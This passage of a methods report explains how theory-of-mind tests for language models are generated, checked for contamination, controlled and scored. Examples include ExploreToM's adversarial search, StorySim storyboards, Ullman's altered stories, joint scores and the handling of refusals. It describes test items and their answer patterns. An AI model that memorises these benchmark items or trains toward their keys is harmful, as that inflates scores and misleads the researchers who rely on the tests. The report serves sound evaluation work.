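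Adding more actions does not guarantee good test items. Sclar and colleagues generated random stories with two to four people and two to four moves, using only ToMi's basic actions. In 69% to 87% of the stories, depending on the number of people and moves, every belief question had the same answer whichever character it was about. Only 5% to 9% of questions had an answer that differed from the facts. Characters who come and go at random usually end up knowing the same things. ExploreToM therefore searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong, instead of using random ones.

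### The cost of natural prose

A tracker produces a dull list of events: somebody entered the study, somebody moved the prototype to the filing cabinet, somebody left. ExploreToM can have a language model rewrite the list as a story, one event at a time. After each step, a language model checks that the beliefs recorded in the tracker still fit the text. Only 41% of stories passed on the first attempt.

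The rewriting makes the answer key less reliable. In Sclar and colleagues' human check, 99% of answers agreed with the key on 100 questions about 12 bare event lists, compared with 89% on another 100 questions about 12 rewritten stories. These samples are small (the second figure is compatible with a true rate of about 81 to 94%), and the two sets used different stories. Still, a drop would be expected, because the tracker doesn't account for any ambiguity that the rewriting introduces.

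One of the paper's own examples shows how this can happen. In the event list, James leaves an operations centre and then Brooklyn leaves, so she sees him go but he can't know that she left after him. In the rewritten story, Brooklyn steps out into the sunlight "while James followed suit", so he can know that she left. The change doesn't affect the questions about where people will look for a poster, because nobody moves it at that point, but it would matter a lot for a question about whether James knows that Brooklyn has left.

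Rewriting also raised the models' average accuracy by 12 percentage points, partly because the new text sometimes stated what a character knew, which also helps children. Sclar and colleagues therefore test models on the bare lists and use the rewritten stories only for training.

### StorySim's storyboard

*Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) presents StorySim, a generator that lets the test-maker specify the events that matter. It starts from a storyboard, D = (C, φ, G, E, n), where C is the set of characters, φ is the kind of action they perform, G is a map of which places connect, E is a list of events that must happen at particular times, and n is the total number of events. StorySim fills the remaining time steps at random, subject to the map and the fixed events.

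For a first-order question, the storyboard has Bob and Alice meet in one place. Alice then moves to a second place while Bob watches, and later to a third without his knowledge. The correct answer to where Bob thinks Alice is would be the second place. The random events must not bring Bob and Alice together again, since he would then learn where she is.

This design lets test-makers change one feature of a story at a time. For example, Getachew and Saparov vary how many steps pass between the last time Bob sees where Alice is and the move that makes his belief false. In ExploreToM, by contrast, the search determines the sequence of events, so test-makers have less control over their timing. The storyboard also allows long stories, some with 100 events, most of which are people walking from room to room.

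Although the items are tedious, twelve students who had never seen the task averaged 96% on 50 questions each. Getachew and Saparov also wrote matching questions about the events themselves, and most models did better on those than on the questions about beliefs. They usually use simple template sentences so that a model's mistakes are less likely to come from misreading the text, although StorySim can have a language model paraphrase the sentences.

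### Answers from logic

Researchers can also use a formal logic to track what each character knows. *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023) generates puzzles from dynamic epistemic logic, which describes what people know and how public announcements change it. In the best-known puzzle, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether they know if they are. Both say they don't know, and each can then work out from the other's answer that they are muddy.

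The solution works by elimination. At first there are four possibilities: both are muddy, only Alice is, only Bob is, or neither is. The father's announcement rules out the last. If only Alice were muddy, she would see Bob's clean forehead and know at once that the mud was on hers, and the same goes for Bob. Since neither knew, both must be muddy. A program called a model checker does this reasoning for every puzzle the generator produces. Sileo and Lernould vary what people can observe, for example by putting a mirror in the room or by replacing the mud with thirst, which only the thirsty person can notice.

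Two language-processing researchers answered 50 puzzles of each type and got 94% right on average. Most of their mistakes came from confusing "knows whether" with "knows that". In a test like this, the answers follow from the rules of the logic, so human disagreement with the answer key is weak evidence that the key is wrong.

This approach takes a narrow view of the mind. The version of the logic that Sileo and Lernould use treats everything a person knows as true, so their characters can be uncertain but can't hold a false belief, as Maxi does. Sileo and Lernould also concede that a logic solver would get a perfect score on their test, although most people would hesitate to say that it has a theory of mind. The same is true of the trackers in ToMi, Hi-ToM and ExploreToM.

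### Simulation and template filling compared

BigToM's stories vary in subject, including oat milk, musical instruments and monkeys, but in every plot something changes and one character may or may not notice. Simulated stories cover far fewer subjects, mostly objects in containers and people in rooms, but they vary in how many characters there are, who is present when, who tells whom, and how deeply the beliefs are nested. ExploreToM adds some variety of subject by having a language model choose the settings.

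A computed answer key is usually more reliable if the stories stay close to the event list. The human check of ExploreToM's event lists found one disagreement in 100 questions. Kim and colleagues discarded more than half of the BigToM items they checked, but they used a stricter standard.

BigToM's errors come from individual sentences, such as the one about Azola's parcel, and somebody has to read the items to find them. A tracker's bugs do more damage but are easier to fix. Once Arodi and Cheung had found the two faults in ToMi, they could correct the code and generate the whole test again. A test-maker can look for such bugs by working out a few stories of each type by hand, as in the stapler example, and comparing the results with the program's. This won't reveal that a story leaves out a fact, such as the location of the pantry, because the person checking the code already knows which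 room the program put it in. To find these omissions, the test-maker has to give the stories to people who have seen only the text.

Template filling covers a wider range of mental states than tracking does, since BigToM also covers desires. A tracker can handle only what somebody has written rules for, mostly where things are, what condition they are in and who has heard about them. Sclar and colleagues focused on beliefs and knowledge because the answers are clear-cut. StorySim also has stories about goals and preferences, but it would be hard to write an update rule for embarrassment or for whether a remark was a hint.

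In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) cover this wider range by using a language model in place of the tracker. They took 895 existing stories, including ones about hints, persuasion and social blunders, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 list what each character believes, intends and feels. This produced 22,343 statements, each labelled for features such as whether it is true and who has access to the information. They chose this model by comparing several models' lists with human annotations of 21 stories, in a project that took more than 1,000 hours of human work. The answer key for the other 895 stories again depends on a language model's judgement.

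## Keeping items new and difficult

When a program picks new names and objects for each story, a model is very unlikely to have seen that exact story before. But the model can still learn how such stories are worded, or the plot they share, even when the names are new.

### What a model can memorise

A small generator of Sally–Anne stories might have 20 names, 30 objects, 20 containers and 10 rooms. It can cast the two characters in 380 ways (20 × 19) and choose the first and second container in another 380. With 30 objects and 10 rooms, that makes about 43 million combinations. In every story, Sally puts the object in the first container, leaves and later returns. Anne can move the object before Sally leaves, while she is out or after she is back. The generator can therefore write about 130 million stories, all of which follow one of these three plots.

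If a million of these stories, drawn at random, end up in a model's training data, the chance that a newly drawn story is one of them is less than 1%, so fresh sampling works well against memorised items. But the model will have seen each plot more than 300,000 times. It can learn that Sally will look in the first container if Anne moved the object while Sally was out, and otherwise in the second. This rule gives the right answer for all 130 million stories. A model that has learned only this rule will fail on a story in which somebody phones Sally to tell her about the move.

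A model can also learn sentence patterns, such as a fixed phrase that always comes before a mistaken belief. Paraphrasing helps against these but doesn't change the plot. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) compare two similar stories. In one, Mark finds a bottle of beer labelled "wine". In the other, a computer engineer finds a hard drive of audio files labelled "video files". The two texts share no sequence of more than three words, yet almost every phrase in one has a counterpart in the other.

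Longer stories allow far more sequences of events. In StorySim's standard setting, eight characters move among six connected places for 100 events. At each step, any one of them can go to any of five other places, giving roughly 40¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰, possible sequences. Getachew and Saparov are right that a model will almost certainly never have seen any of their stories. Still, every first-order story has the same plot, in which Bob misses Alice's last move. A model trained on enough of them could learn to find the place where the two meet and report where Alice went next.

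### Searching for copied text

The most direct way to check for copied items is to search for shared text. Getachew and Saparov searched C4, a large collection of web pages that developers often use as training data, for any five-word sequence from their first-order stories or the paraphrased versions. They found none.

This makes it unlikely that the stories are in C4. They could still be in other training data, which outsiders usually can't search. OpenAI does not publish what it trained GPT-4 on, but Shapira and colleagues point out that it has acknowledged including test data from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. An exact search also misses any passage in which one word in every five has changed, and it can't match plots, so the stories about the beer and the hard drive would pass it easily.

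Finding no matches at all is also a little surprising. Ordinary prose is full of stock phrases such as "at the end of the", so the paraphrased stories would probably contain a few that also appear on the web. It is therefore unclear how sensitive the search was.

### Familiar plots and random ones

Researchers can look for a memorised plot by comparing a model's score on a famous story with its score on unfamiliar ones. Getachew and Saparov used StorySim to write the Sally–Anne story in five events, along with random first-order stories of the same length. GPT-4 scored 100% on the classic plot and 75% on the random ones. DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out its reasoning before answering), scored 100% and 87%.

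These gaps are what we would expect if the models had memorized the classic plot, but the stories may also differ in difficulty even though they are equally long. The Sally–Anne story has one object and two places to look, while the random stories have people walking between rooms, which might be harder for a model even if neither kind of story was in its training data. The comparison shows that a perfect score on Sally–Anne does not carry over to other first-order stories, but it can't tell us how much of the difference comes from memorization.

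Newer models do better on at least one less familiar plot. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the containers changed places, and the models estimated how likely the character was to look in each. GPT-5 gave the right container a probability of about 100% in every condition. The older GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others, and sometimes chose the container that was now in the right one's old position.

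### Altering a familiar story

Researchers can also change one detail of a familiar story so that the right answer changes too. A model that only reproduces the usual ending will keep giving the old answer. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made four such changes to each of two stories from Kosinski's study. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. Ullman gave the altered stories to GPT-3.5, the best model in the first version of Kosinski's study.

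Those stories have been online since 2023, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new ones based on the same changes. They gave the new stories to four reasoning models (GPT-5, Claude, R1 and Grok 3 mini). The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong belief and the four newer models' combined share of the available points.

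| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer (Ullman) | Points won by reasoning models (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 81% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 88% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 13% |
| The cat is on the containers instead of in them | 97% | 0% |
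| Mark phones John about the move | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | – |

GPT-3.5 preferred the wrong answer in all eight cases. Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. A machine might correctly answer a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 but fail completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would say that it multiplies with 99% accuracy, because it has evidently memorised the small products without learning how to multiply. GPT-3.5's answers were also fragile. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that the model also got a follow-up question about the transparent bag wrong, but according to a later correction, this happened only because the prompt contained an extra space.

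Shapira and colleagues made the same kinds of change to many more of Kosinski's stories and found that some newer models did worse than older ones. GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on the original transfer stories, but none when the containers were transparent or the object was on them rather than in them. Text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, scored 67% and 71% on these two changes. A model that was merely confused would have got some answers right by luck, so GPT-4 seems to have learned that characters in such stories are mistaken.

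Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. People seldom write about someone who sees where an object is and then finds it there, so surprising endings may be the norm in the training data. Developers also train newer models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as important, even a label that the character can't read.

Gandhi and colleagues, who built BigToM, object that GPT-4 made these errors because it did not realise what the character could see, not because it failed to reason about belief. They report that it succeeded once they added a sentence saying that the character can see through the transparent object, or can't read the language on the label.

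Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by spelling out one step at a time in 14 stories about transparent containers. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time on the unmodified versions, and adding that anyone can see inside the container made no difference. Its accuracy rose to 40% when the character read the label and then looked at the container, and to 90% when she also recognised what was inside. As a check, they changed the last sentence so that she recognised what the label said, and accuracy fell to 27%.

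Their results support Gandhi and colleagues on the source of the failure, since GPT-4 usually answered correctly once it was told what the character had perceived. They don't support the remedy, at least in this wording. A sentence saying that somebody recognises the contents comes close to stating her belief, so the 90% is not strong evidence that GPT-4 can infer beliefs. In everyday life, people infer much of what others believe by noticing what they can see, so a model that can't do this will mispredict people, however its failure is classified.

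Some of the failures are due to flaws in the stories. For example, the version in which Mark phones John still says at the end that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Raters in Gandhi and colleagues' study gave Ullman's stories an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for Kosinski's.

By 2026, most of the changes no longer caused the models much trouble. Reasoning seems to help, since Claude scored 100% on the five changes that the models mostly handled, but only 70% with its reasoning switched off. The models still failed when the containers were transparent or the object was on top of them. De Haan and colleagues suspect this is because one has to picture the scene to realise that the object is in plain view.

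A simpler explanation is that their stories are ambiguous. In Ullman's version, the cat is on the box and John looks around the room when he comes back, so he would see the cat. In the new version, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is away. The story doesn't mention Adu looking around when he comes back, and it ends by saying that he doesn't know what happened. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. It may have been following a memorised plot, but a careful reader could give the same answer. There is only one story for each change, so a single ambiguous sentence can produce a score of zero. People's answers to the same stories would help show which explanation is right.

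*To Think or Not To Think* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than their non-reasoning counterparts on three other test sets, including Hi-ToM. It also found that longer answers were more likely to be wrong.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

Altering stories by hand is slow, whereas ExploreToM's search for difficult stories is automatic. It uses A*, a standard method for finding a cheap path through a very large number of options. Here, a path is a story that grows by three actions at a time. For each unfinished story s, the program computes a cost:

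f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

It then extends the story with the lowest cost. The term g(s) is the share of questions about s that the model answers correctly, so a story costs less if the model gets more wrong. The term h(s) is a penalty for stories that are unlikely to end up in the form the test-maker wants, for example with three people and four changes to the world. To estimate it, the program tries out random continuations and finds the share q that meet these conditions:

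h(s) = α(1 − q)

Sclar and colleagues used 50 continuations and set α to 0.1, so the model's accuracy counts for much more than the conditions. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions about one unfinished story correctly, and 10 of the story's 50 continuations meet the conditions. The story's cost is 0.40 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48. For another story, the model answers 45% correctly and 45 of the 50 continuations meet the conditions, so the cost is 0.45 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.46. The program extends the second story because its cost is lower, even though the model answers slightly more of its questions correctly.

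In textbook A*, g is the length of the path so far, which never falls as steps are added, and under certain conditions the method is guaranteed to find the shortest path. ExploreToM has no such guarantee, because a model's accuracy can rise or fall as a story continues and the program searches only some of the possible continuations.

Using A* search to build the stories may matter less than keeping only the hardest ones. Sclar and colleagues had the program write whole stories at random and keep the hardest, using the same number of accuracy checks. Accuracy on the A* stories was only two percentage points lower, though those stories were also 1.6 actions shorter on average.

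### What a score on selected stories means

ExploreToM became known for GPT-4o answering only 9% of questions correctly. That score covers only first-order questions about the hardest of 18 groups of stories, in which people come and go and move objects between containers and rooms. GPT-4o scored up to 77% on the other groups and averaged 38% across all 18. On a random sample of 1,000 questions about the stories built to be difficult for it, GPT-4o scored 61%. That sample included second-order questions, which the search was not designed to make difficult.

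The program chose stories because GPT-4o made mistakes on them, so neither 9% nor 61% is an estimate of how well it reasons about beliefs in general. Choosing stories this way can lower a score a lot even if a model has no particular weakness. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the story. If it answers ten questions on each of 50 stories and we keep only the story with the most errors, there is a 97% chance that it got seven or fewer of that story's questions right. If we asked those ten questions again, it would average nine correct answers.

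A selected set contains some mistakes that come from the model's weaknesses and persist when the questions are repeated, along with others that do not persist. The score also depends on how long the program searches, since a longer search would find stories on which the same model does worse.

Sclar and colleagues checked whether stories built to be difficult for one model were also difficult for others. The table shows the percentage of belief questions each model answered correctly.

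| Stories built against | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 | 68 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 61 | 32 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68 | 74 | 30 |

Each model did worst on the stories built against it, but the other models had trouble with them too, so the search also finds weaknesses that models share. The table also shows why such sets are bad for ranking models. GPT-4o beats Llama by 11 points on stories built against Llama, but by only one point on stories built against GPT-4o. On the stories built against Mixtral, which are fairer to both, it leads by six points. Selected stories are best used to find out what a model gets wrong, because estimating how often it is wrong requires stories that weren't chosen for difficulty.

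### Training on a public generator

Sclar and colleagues also used ExploreToM to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 79,700 questions with stories and answers. They then tested it on older test sets. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, but only from 75% to 81% on BigToM. On FANToM, a test about conversations that people join and leave, its score stayed close to zero (0.3% before training and 0.2% after).

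The gains were largest on the tests that most resemble the training stories. In ToMi and Hi-ToM, as in ExploreToM, people move objects and leave rooms. BigToM has different plots. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on FANToM to its conversations, which are much longer than any text the model trained on. FANToM also gives credit only if a model answers a whole group of questions correctly. The model did learn more than a fixed list of plots, because it still did well on new ExploreToM stories with more people and actions. But someone who saw only the 95% on ToMi might conclude that a small model had nearly mastered theory of mind.

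The result points to a risk in publishing a generator. Developers can train on its output without seeing a test item, and a search for copied text would not detect this. The code for ExploreToM and StorySim is public. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) adds that training on sets with exploitable patterns gives a false impression of theory of mind.

Sclar and colleagues see an advantage in being able to repeat the search against any new model, including one trained on earlier stories. Repeating it helps find remaining mistakes, but only among the kinds of action the generator allows. To learn whether the training generalizes, a test-maker needs some plots that the public version of the generator can't produce, and should keep them private until after the test.

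### ToMi and BigToM in 2025 and 2026

ToMi has been public since 2019 and BigToM since 2023. Researchers often describe both as saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Yi, Zhu and colleagues left both out of their experiments in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) for this reason, citing earlier studies. Models' actual scores on the two tests vary more than this description suggests.

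Kim and colleagues' 2025 cleaned version of BigToM looks saturated. Without special prompting, every model they tested scored between 94% and 99%. The same models made many errors on a reworded version of ToMi. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its highest setting, got 97% of false-belief questions right but only 49% of true-belief ones. O3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, got 99.5% and 28.5%. These models seem to answer almost any story of this kind as if the character were mistaken, as GPT-4 did with the transparent containers. Some of the errors may come from the test itself, since ToMi has had wrong labels and missing facts.

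*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reported lower scores on parts of the original sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 85% on BigToM and 71% on ToMi, slightly below the much older GPT-3.5, which scored 87% and 72%. In 2023, Shapira and colleagues measured 70% on ToMi for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that models had not improved in three years.

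Another explanation is that the models in Chung and colleagues' study had to reply with just the label of an option, which leaves little room for visible reasoning. They also answered BigToM items that nobody had checked for human agreement, although Chung and colleagues did remove 50 whose stories lacked the event on which the answer depended. If about 40% of the items are as clear as the ones Kim and colleagues kept, a model could get 98% of those right, match the answer key on 76% of the rest, and score 85% overall. Scores of 85% on the full set and 98% on the cleaned set could therefore reflect the same ability. A higher score also isn't necessarily better on items where people disagree with the key.

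A near-perfect score on an old set is also hard to interpret. Shapira and colleagues noticed in 2023 that models did best on the oldest tests. They suggested that this may be because researchers design newer tests to be harder, or because models have had more opportunity to train on the older ones. Both are probably true, but the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes. A test on which every model gets 94% or more also can't show whether a later model is any better.

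New stories can restore some of that room for improvement. On second-order questions about StorySim stories with 100 events, the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, differed by only nine percentage points. Both models did much better on the matching questions about events, so length alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

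## Control conditions and scoring rules

A model can answer correctly about a story it has never seen by using a shortcut that has nothing to do with belief, such as always naming the place where the object started. To catch such shortcuts, test-makers add control conditions, changing one feature of an item to see whether the answers change as they should. A model that always uses the same shortcut can get half marks under one scoring rule and none under another.

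### What each control rules out

A model that always treats the character as mistaken fails the true-belief version of an item, and one that always answers with the actual state of the world fails the false-belief version. BigToM, from Gandhi and colleagues, has two further controls.

One control condition replaces the real change with an unrelated event, such as a musician starting to play, so Noor's pitcher still holds oat milk whether or not she notices the music. A model that treats anything a character notices as a reason for her to change her mind will get this condition wrong.

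The control also shows how well a model performs when nobody has a false belief. LLaMA-65B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, chose the right action 47% of the time when the character had missed a real change and 56% of the time when she had missed only a harmless event. Most of its trouble with these items therefore had little to do with false beliefs.

A high score on the harmless-event control is weaker evidence of theory of mind, because the right answer is always the original state. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had to infer a belief from an action in stories that stated the initial belief, it got 99% of the harmless-event items right. When the event did change the state, it got 96% of the false-belief items right but only 12% of the true-belief ones. It would have done about as well by naming the original state every time.

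Gandhi and colleagues also wrote each item with and without a sentence stating what the character believed at the start, to catch models that just repeat it. When they added the sentence to the forward-belief items, GPT-3.5-turbo's false-belief score rose from 69% to 95%, but its true-belief score fell from 81% to 35%. From the false-belief items alone, the sentence would seem to help the model, as it helps children. Leaving the sentence out makes the items only slightly harder. The respondent then has to infer the initial belief from what the character first saw, which LLaMA-65B did correctly 92% of the time and GPT-4 99%.

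The order in which a story mentions places can also give away the answer. In the usual Sally–Anne story, the basket comes first and the box last, so a model can pass the false-belief item by naming whichever container it read about first. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, how the last sentence is worded, which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Each place is mentioned twice. A model that always names the first place mentioned, or always names the last, will be right in exactly half of the versions.

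*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a similar control, which randomises the order of clauses in stories about colours. A model that does much better with one order than the other is probably repeating the last colour it read. The stories also mention two colours, because a model could copy the answer if there were only one. A model with three billion parameters scored 94% on stories with one colour and 28% on stories with two, which is worse than guessing. It tended to give the true colour instead of the one the character believed to be true.

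Multiple-choice tests need the same care with the order of the options. The team behind *ToMBench* (2024), a broad set of theory-of-mind questions, found in a pilot that GPT-4 models gave very consistent answers whatever the order, so it tested them with only one. That saved money, but the finding may not hold for other models. It is safer to put the right answer in each position equally often. (Asking about the events themselves is another control, which checks whether the model followed the plot.)

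### The joint score

Suppose a test has equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief items, each with two possible answers. The table shows the expected scores of four strategies.

| Strategy | True-belief items | False-belief items | Average | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the original state | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always name the current state | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
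| Track the character's belief | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three strategies have the same average score. The joint score is the share of matched pairs with both items right, and a model that ignores whether the character noticed the change scores zero. A model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average (½ × ½), so a joint score of 20% is no evidence of ability, even though either fixed rule would score zero.

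In BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues count a correct answer to a false-belief item only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. They argue that a model may pass the false-belief item because it failed to detect that anything had changed.

The separate scores for true-belief and false-belief items only set limits on the joint score, so researchers have to record the answers pair by pair to calculate it. If a model gets 80% of the true-belief items and 70% of the false-belief items right, its joint score could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. It would be 70% if the model failed both items whenever it failed the true-belief one, and 50% if it never failed both.

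The joint score also has drawbacks. One item with a wrong answer key spoils the whole pair, and the score falls as groups get larger. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, will get 90% of pairs right but only 44% of groups of sixteen, the size Kosinski used. Scores on *FANToM* (2023) also drop sharply when a model has to answer every type of question about the same belief correctly. Joint scores from tests with different group sizes therefore aren't comparable. A joint score also doesn't reveal when a model relies on a rule based on the one sentence that differs between the two versions.

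Harmless-event items are best left out of the main score. On a test where they make up half the items, a model that always names the original state would score 75%. Including such items can also change which model scores higher. Chung and colleagues compared language models with Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Across nine tests, Jev scored 73.2% and GPT-3.5 71.6%. After they removed 920 control questions, 600 of them from BigToM, Jev scored 69.1% and GPT-3.5 70.9%. On the 96 belief questions that remained from ToMi, Jev scored 50% and GPT-3.5 83%.

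### What a worked example changes

Gandhi and colleagues tested GPT-4 with four prompts: no example, an instruction to reason step by step, one worked example, and one worked example with reasoning. On backward-belief items without a stated initial belief, the example raised GPT-4's false-belief score from 53% to 85% but lowered its true-belief score from 86% to 68%.

The two items in a pair have opposite correct answers, so a model that gets exactly one right must have given the same answer to both, assuming it never answered outside the two options. Subtracting the published joint score from each separate score shows how often this happened.

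| Prompt | True-belief score | False-belief score | Both right | Current state both times | Original state both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 86% | 53% | 40% | 46% | 13% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 84% | 54% | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| One example | 68% | 85% | 53% | 15% | 32% |
| One example with reasoning | 83% | 75% | 58% | 25% | 17% |

Without an example, GPT-4 named the current state in both versions of nearly half the stories. With an example, it named the original state in both versions more often than it had without one. It gained 32 points on false-belief items, 13 from stories where it now answered both versions correctly and 19 from stories where it named the original state whether or not the character had noticed the change.

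The choice of example probably explains this. Kofi, a fisherman, has repaired his net, and monkeys tear it while he isn't looking. The right answer, option (a), is that he believes the net is in good condition. This is a false-belief item, so a model can learn from it that the original state is the right answer. An example of each kind of item, with the right answers in different positions, would give the model fewer hints.

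Gandhi and colleagues say that one example consistently improved performance across models and conditions. The joint scores mostly support this, but text-davinci-003's fell from 65% to 60% with the example on forward-belief items without a stated belief. The researchers also argue that models should get an example because the people they tested did. That is reasonable, but the example with reasoning gives models more than those people got, and the researchers concede that a model can solve most items by copying its pattern.

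Other tests don't show a consistent benefit from any one prompt. Getachew and Saparov tried twelve wordings of the instructions for StorySim, and most made no significant difference. Step-by-step reasoning didn't significantly help GPT-4 or R1 either. Giving the Qwen 3.5 models three examples raised the smallest model's score by six points but changed the others' scores little. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models without built-in reasoning improved when told to reason step by step, while reasoning models improved when their reasoning was kept short. Test-makers who want to use each model's best prompt should choose it on separate items, because picking the highest of several scores on the same items overstates what the model can do.

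### Choosing, writing or completing the answer

In a multiple-choice test, a model can guess. If it knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among m options on the rest, its expected score s is k + (1 − k)/m. Rearranging gives

k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

After correcting for random guessing, a score of 60% becomes 20% on a test with two options, but 57% on one with fifteen, such as Hi-ToM. The correction does not work for a model that always names the original state, because that model isn't guessing.

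In a multiple-choice question, the model can see which answers are possible. With free answers, the model has to come up with the answer itself, and somebody has to decide whether "on the counter, by the fridge" matches the answer key. *FANToM* found that models did significantly worse on free answers than on multiple choice. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses free answers to test beliefs about beliefs so that models can't rely on the options, though it also provides a multiple-choice version.

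*ToMChallenges* (2023) compared six formats on the same stories, including true/false questions, multiple choice, filling in a blank and completing a text. On the Sally–Anne stories, text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 all did best at completing a text. On the stories about mislabelled containers, text-davinci-003 did best at completing a text, GPT-3.5-turbo at multiple choice, and GPT-4 at filling in blanks. A ranking of these models could therefore depend on the format.

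Researchers can also skip the answer and read off how probable the model finds each possible ending. Trott and colleagues gave 41 open models a passage that stopped just before the last word, as in "John looks for the book in the", and computed

log odds = log P(original place) − log P(new place)

If a model gives a probability of 6% to "box", the original place, and 2% to "basket", the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive value counts as choosing the original place. This method avoids refusals and shows how strongly the model prefers one answer, but it requires access to the probabilities and doesn't suit models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

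Log odds can also reveal a sensitivity to belief that a count of right answers misses. Across the 41 models, the log odds of the original place were on average 1.5 lower when the character had seen the move, as they should be. But a model with log odds of 2.5 in the false-belief version and 1.0 in the true-belief one would show this shift and still choose the original place every time. Taken individually, only 14 models were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen, and the average accuracy was 56%. Studies should report both sensitivity and accuracy, because a character's knowledge can shift a model's log odds in the right direction without shifting them enough to make its answer correct.

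The verb in the last sentence also affected the answers. People and models, especially larger models, chose the original place more often after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". One explanation is that people often say "he thinks" when they suspect that he is wrong. The verb did not affect children's answers, but a test for models should use both wordings equally often in the true-belief and false-belief versions, as Trott and colleagues did.

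### Refusals and cut-off answers

Some replies contain no answer. On StorySim's false-belief stories, GPT-4's most common error was to say there was not enough information, even though the prompt said there was. R1's most common error was to run out of space before it finished reasoning. In the first-order stories, GPT-4's accuracy varied mainly with how often it refused to answer, and R1 did better in some conditions largely because it finished more often.

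If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and leaves 25 unanswered, it scores 60% on all questions and 80% on those it answered. The 60% should be the main score, because a model could raise the other by declining difficult questions. Reports should give the number of missing answers next to the main score, because a model that can't finish has a different problem from one that misjudges what a character believes. For the joint score, a pair counts as incorrect if the answer to either item is missing.

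Chung and colleagues follow this rule, and their results show why the reason for a missing answer matters. When models had to choose an answer together with a reason for it, 8.3% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies counted as invalid or failed. Nearly all of these were requests the server rejected because it received too many at once, so the model never answered. Resending such requests makes more sense than marking them wrong. Of Jev's replies, 7.5% were invalid, mostly because the probabilities added up to about 0.99 or 1.01 instead of 1, even though the choice itself might have been right. Counting these as errors is fair if another program needs valid probabilities, but it doesn't measure theory of mind.

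If answers are cut off, evaluators should raise the length limit for every model. Refusals are harder to deal with, because "not enough information" may be the right response to a flawed item, such as a ToMi story that doesn't say where the pantry is. If many models decline the same item, someone should check it for flaws.

Test-makers can also word the prompt to discourage refusals. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to score all models' outputs by the same criteria. It allows them to revise prompts to reduce refusals if they document each change and its effect. Documentation matters because such changes can confound comparisons between prompts. For example, BigToM's step-by-step prompt for chat models included an instruction always to pick an option, but its plain prompt did not, so a difference between the two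 scores may not be due to the step-by-step reasoning.

### Margins of error for related items

Even a model with a fixed level of ability will score a little higher on some sets of stories than on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from all the items that the test-maker could have used. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the 95% confidence interval is

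p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 90% on 200 items has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so the margin of error is about four points either way, from 86% to 94%. Each BigToM condition has 200 items, one from each template, so this margin roughly applies to any 90% score in a single condition. The change in GPT-4's true-belief score from 86% to 68% is far too large to be due to chance.

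With 5,000 independent items, the margin would shrink to 0.8 points. But BigToM's 5,000 items are not independent, since each template yields 25 of them. Statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

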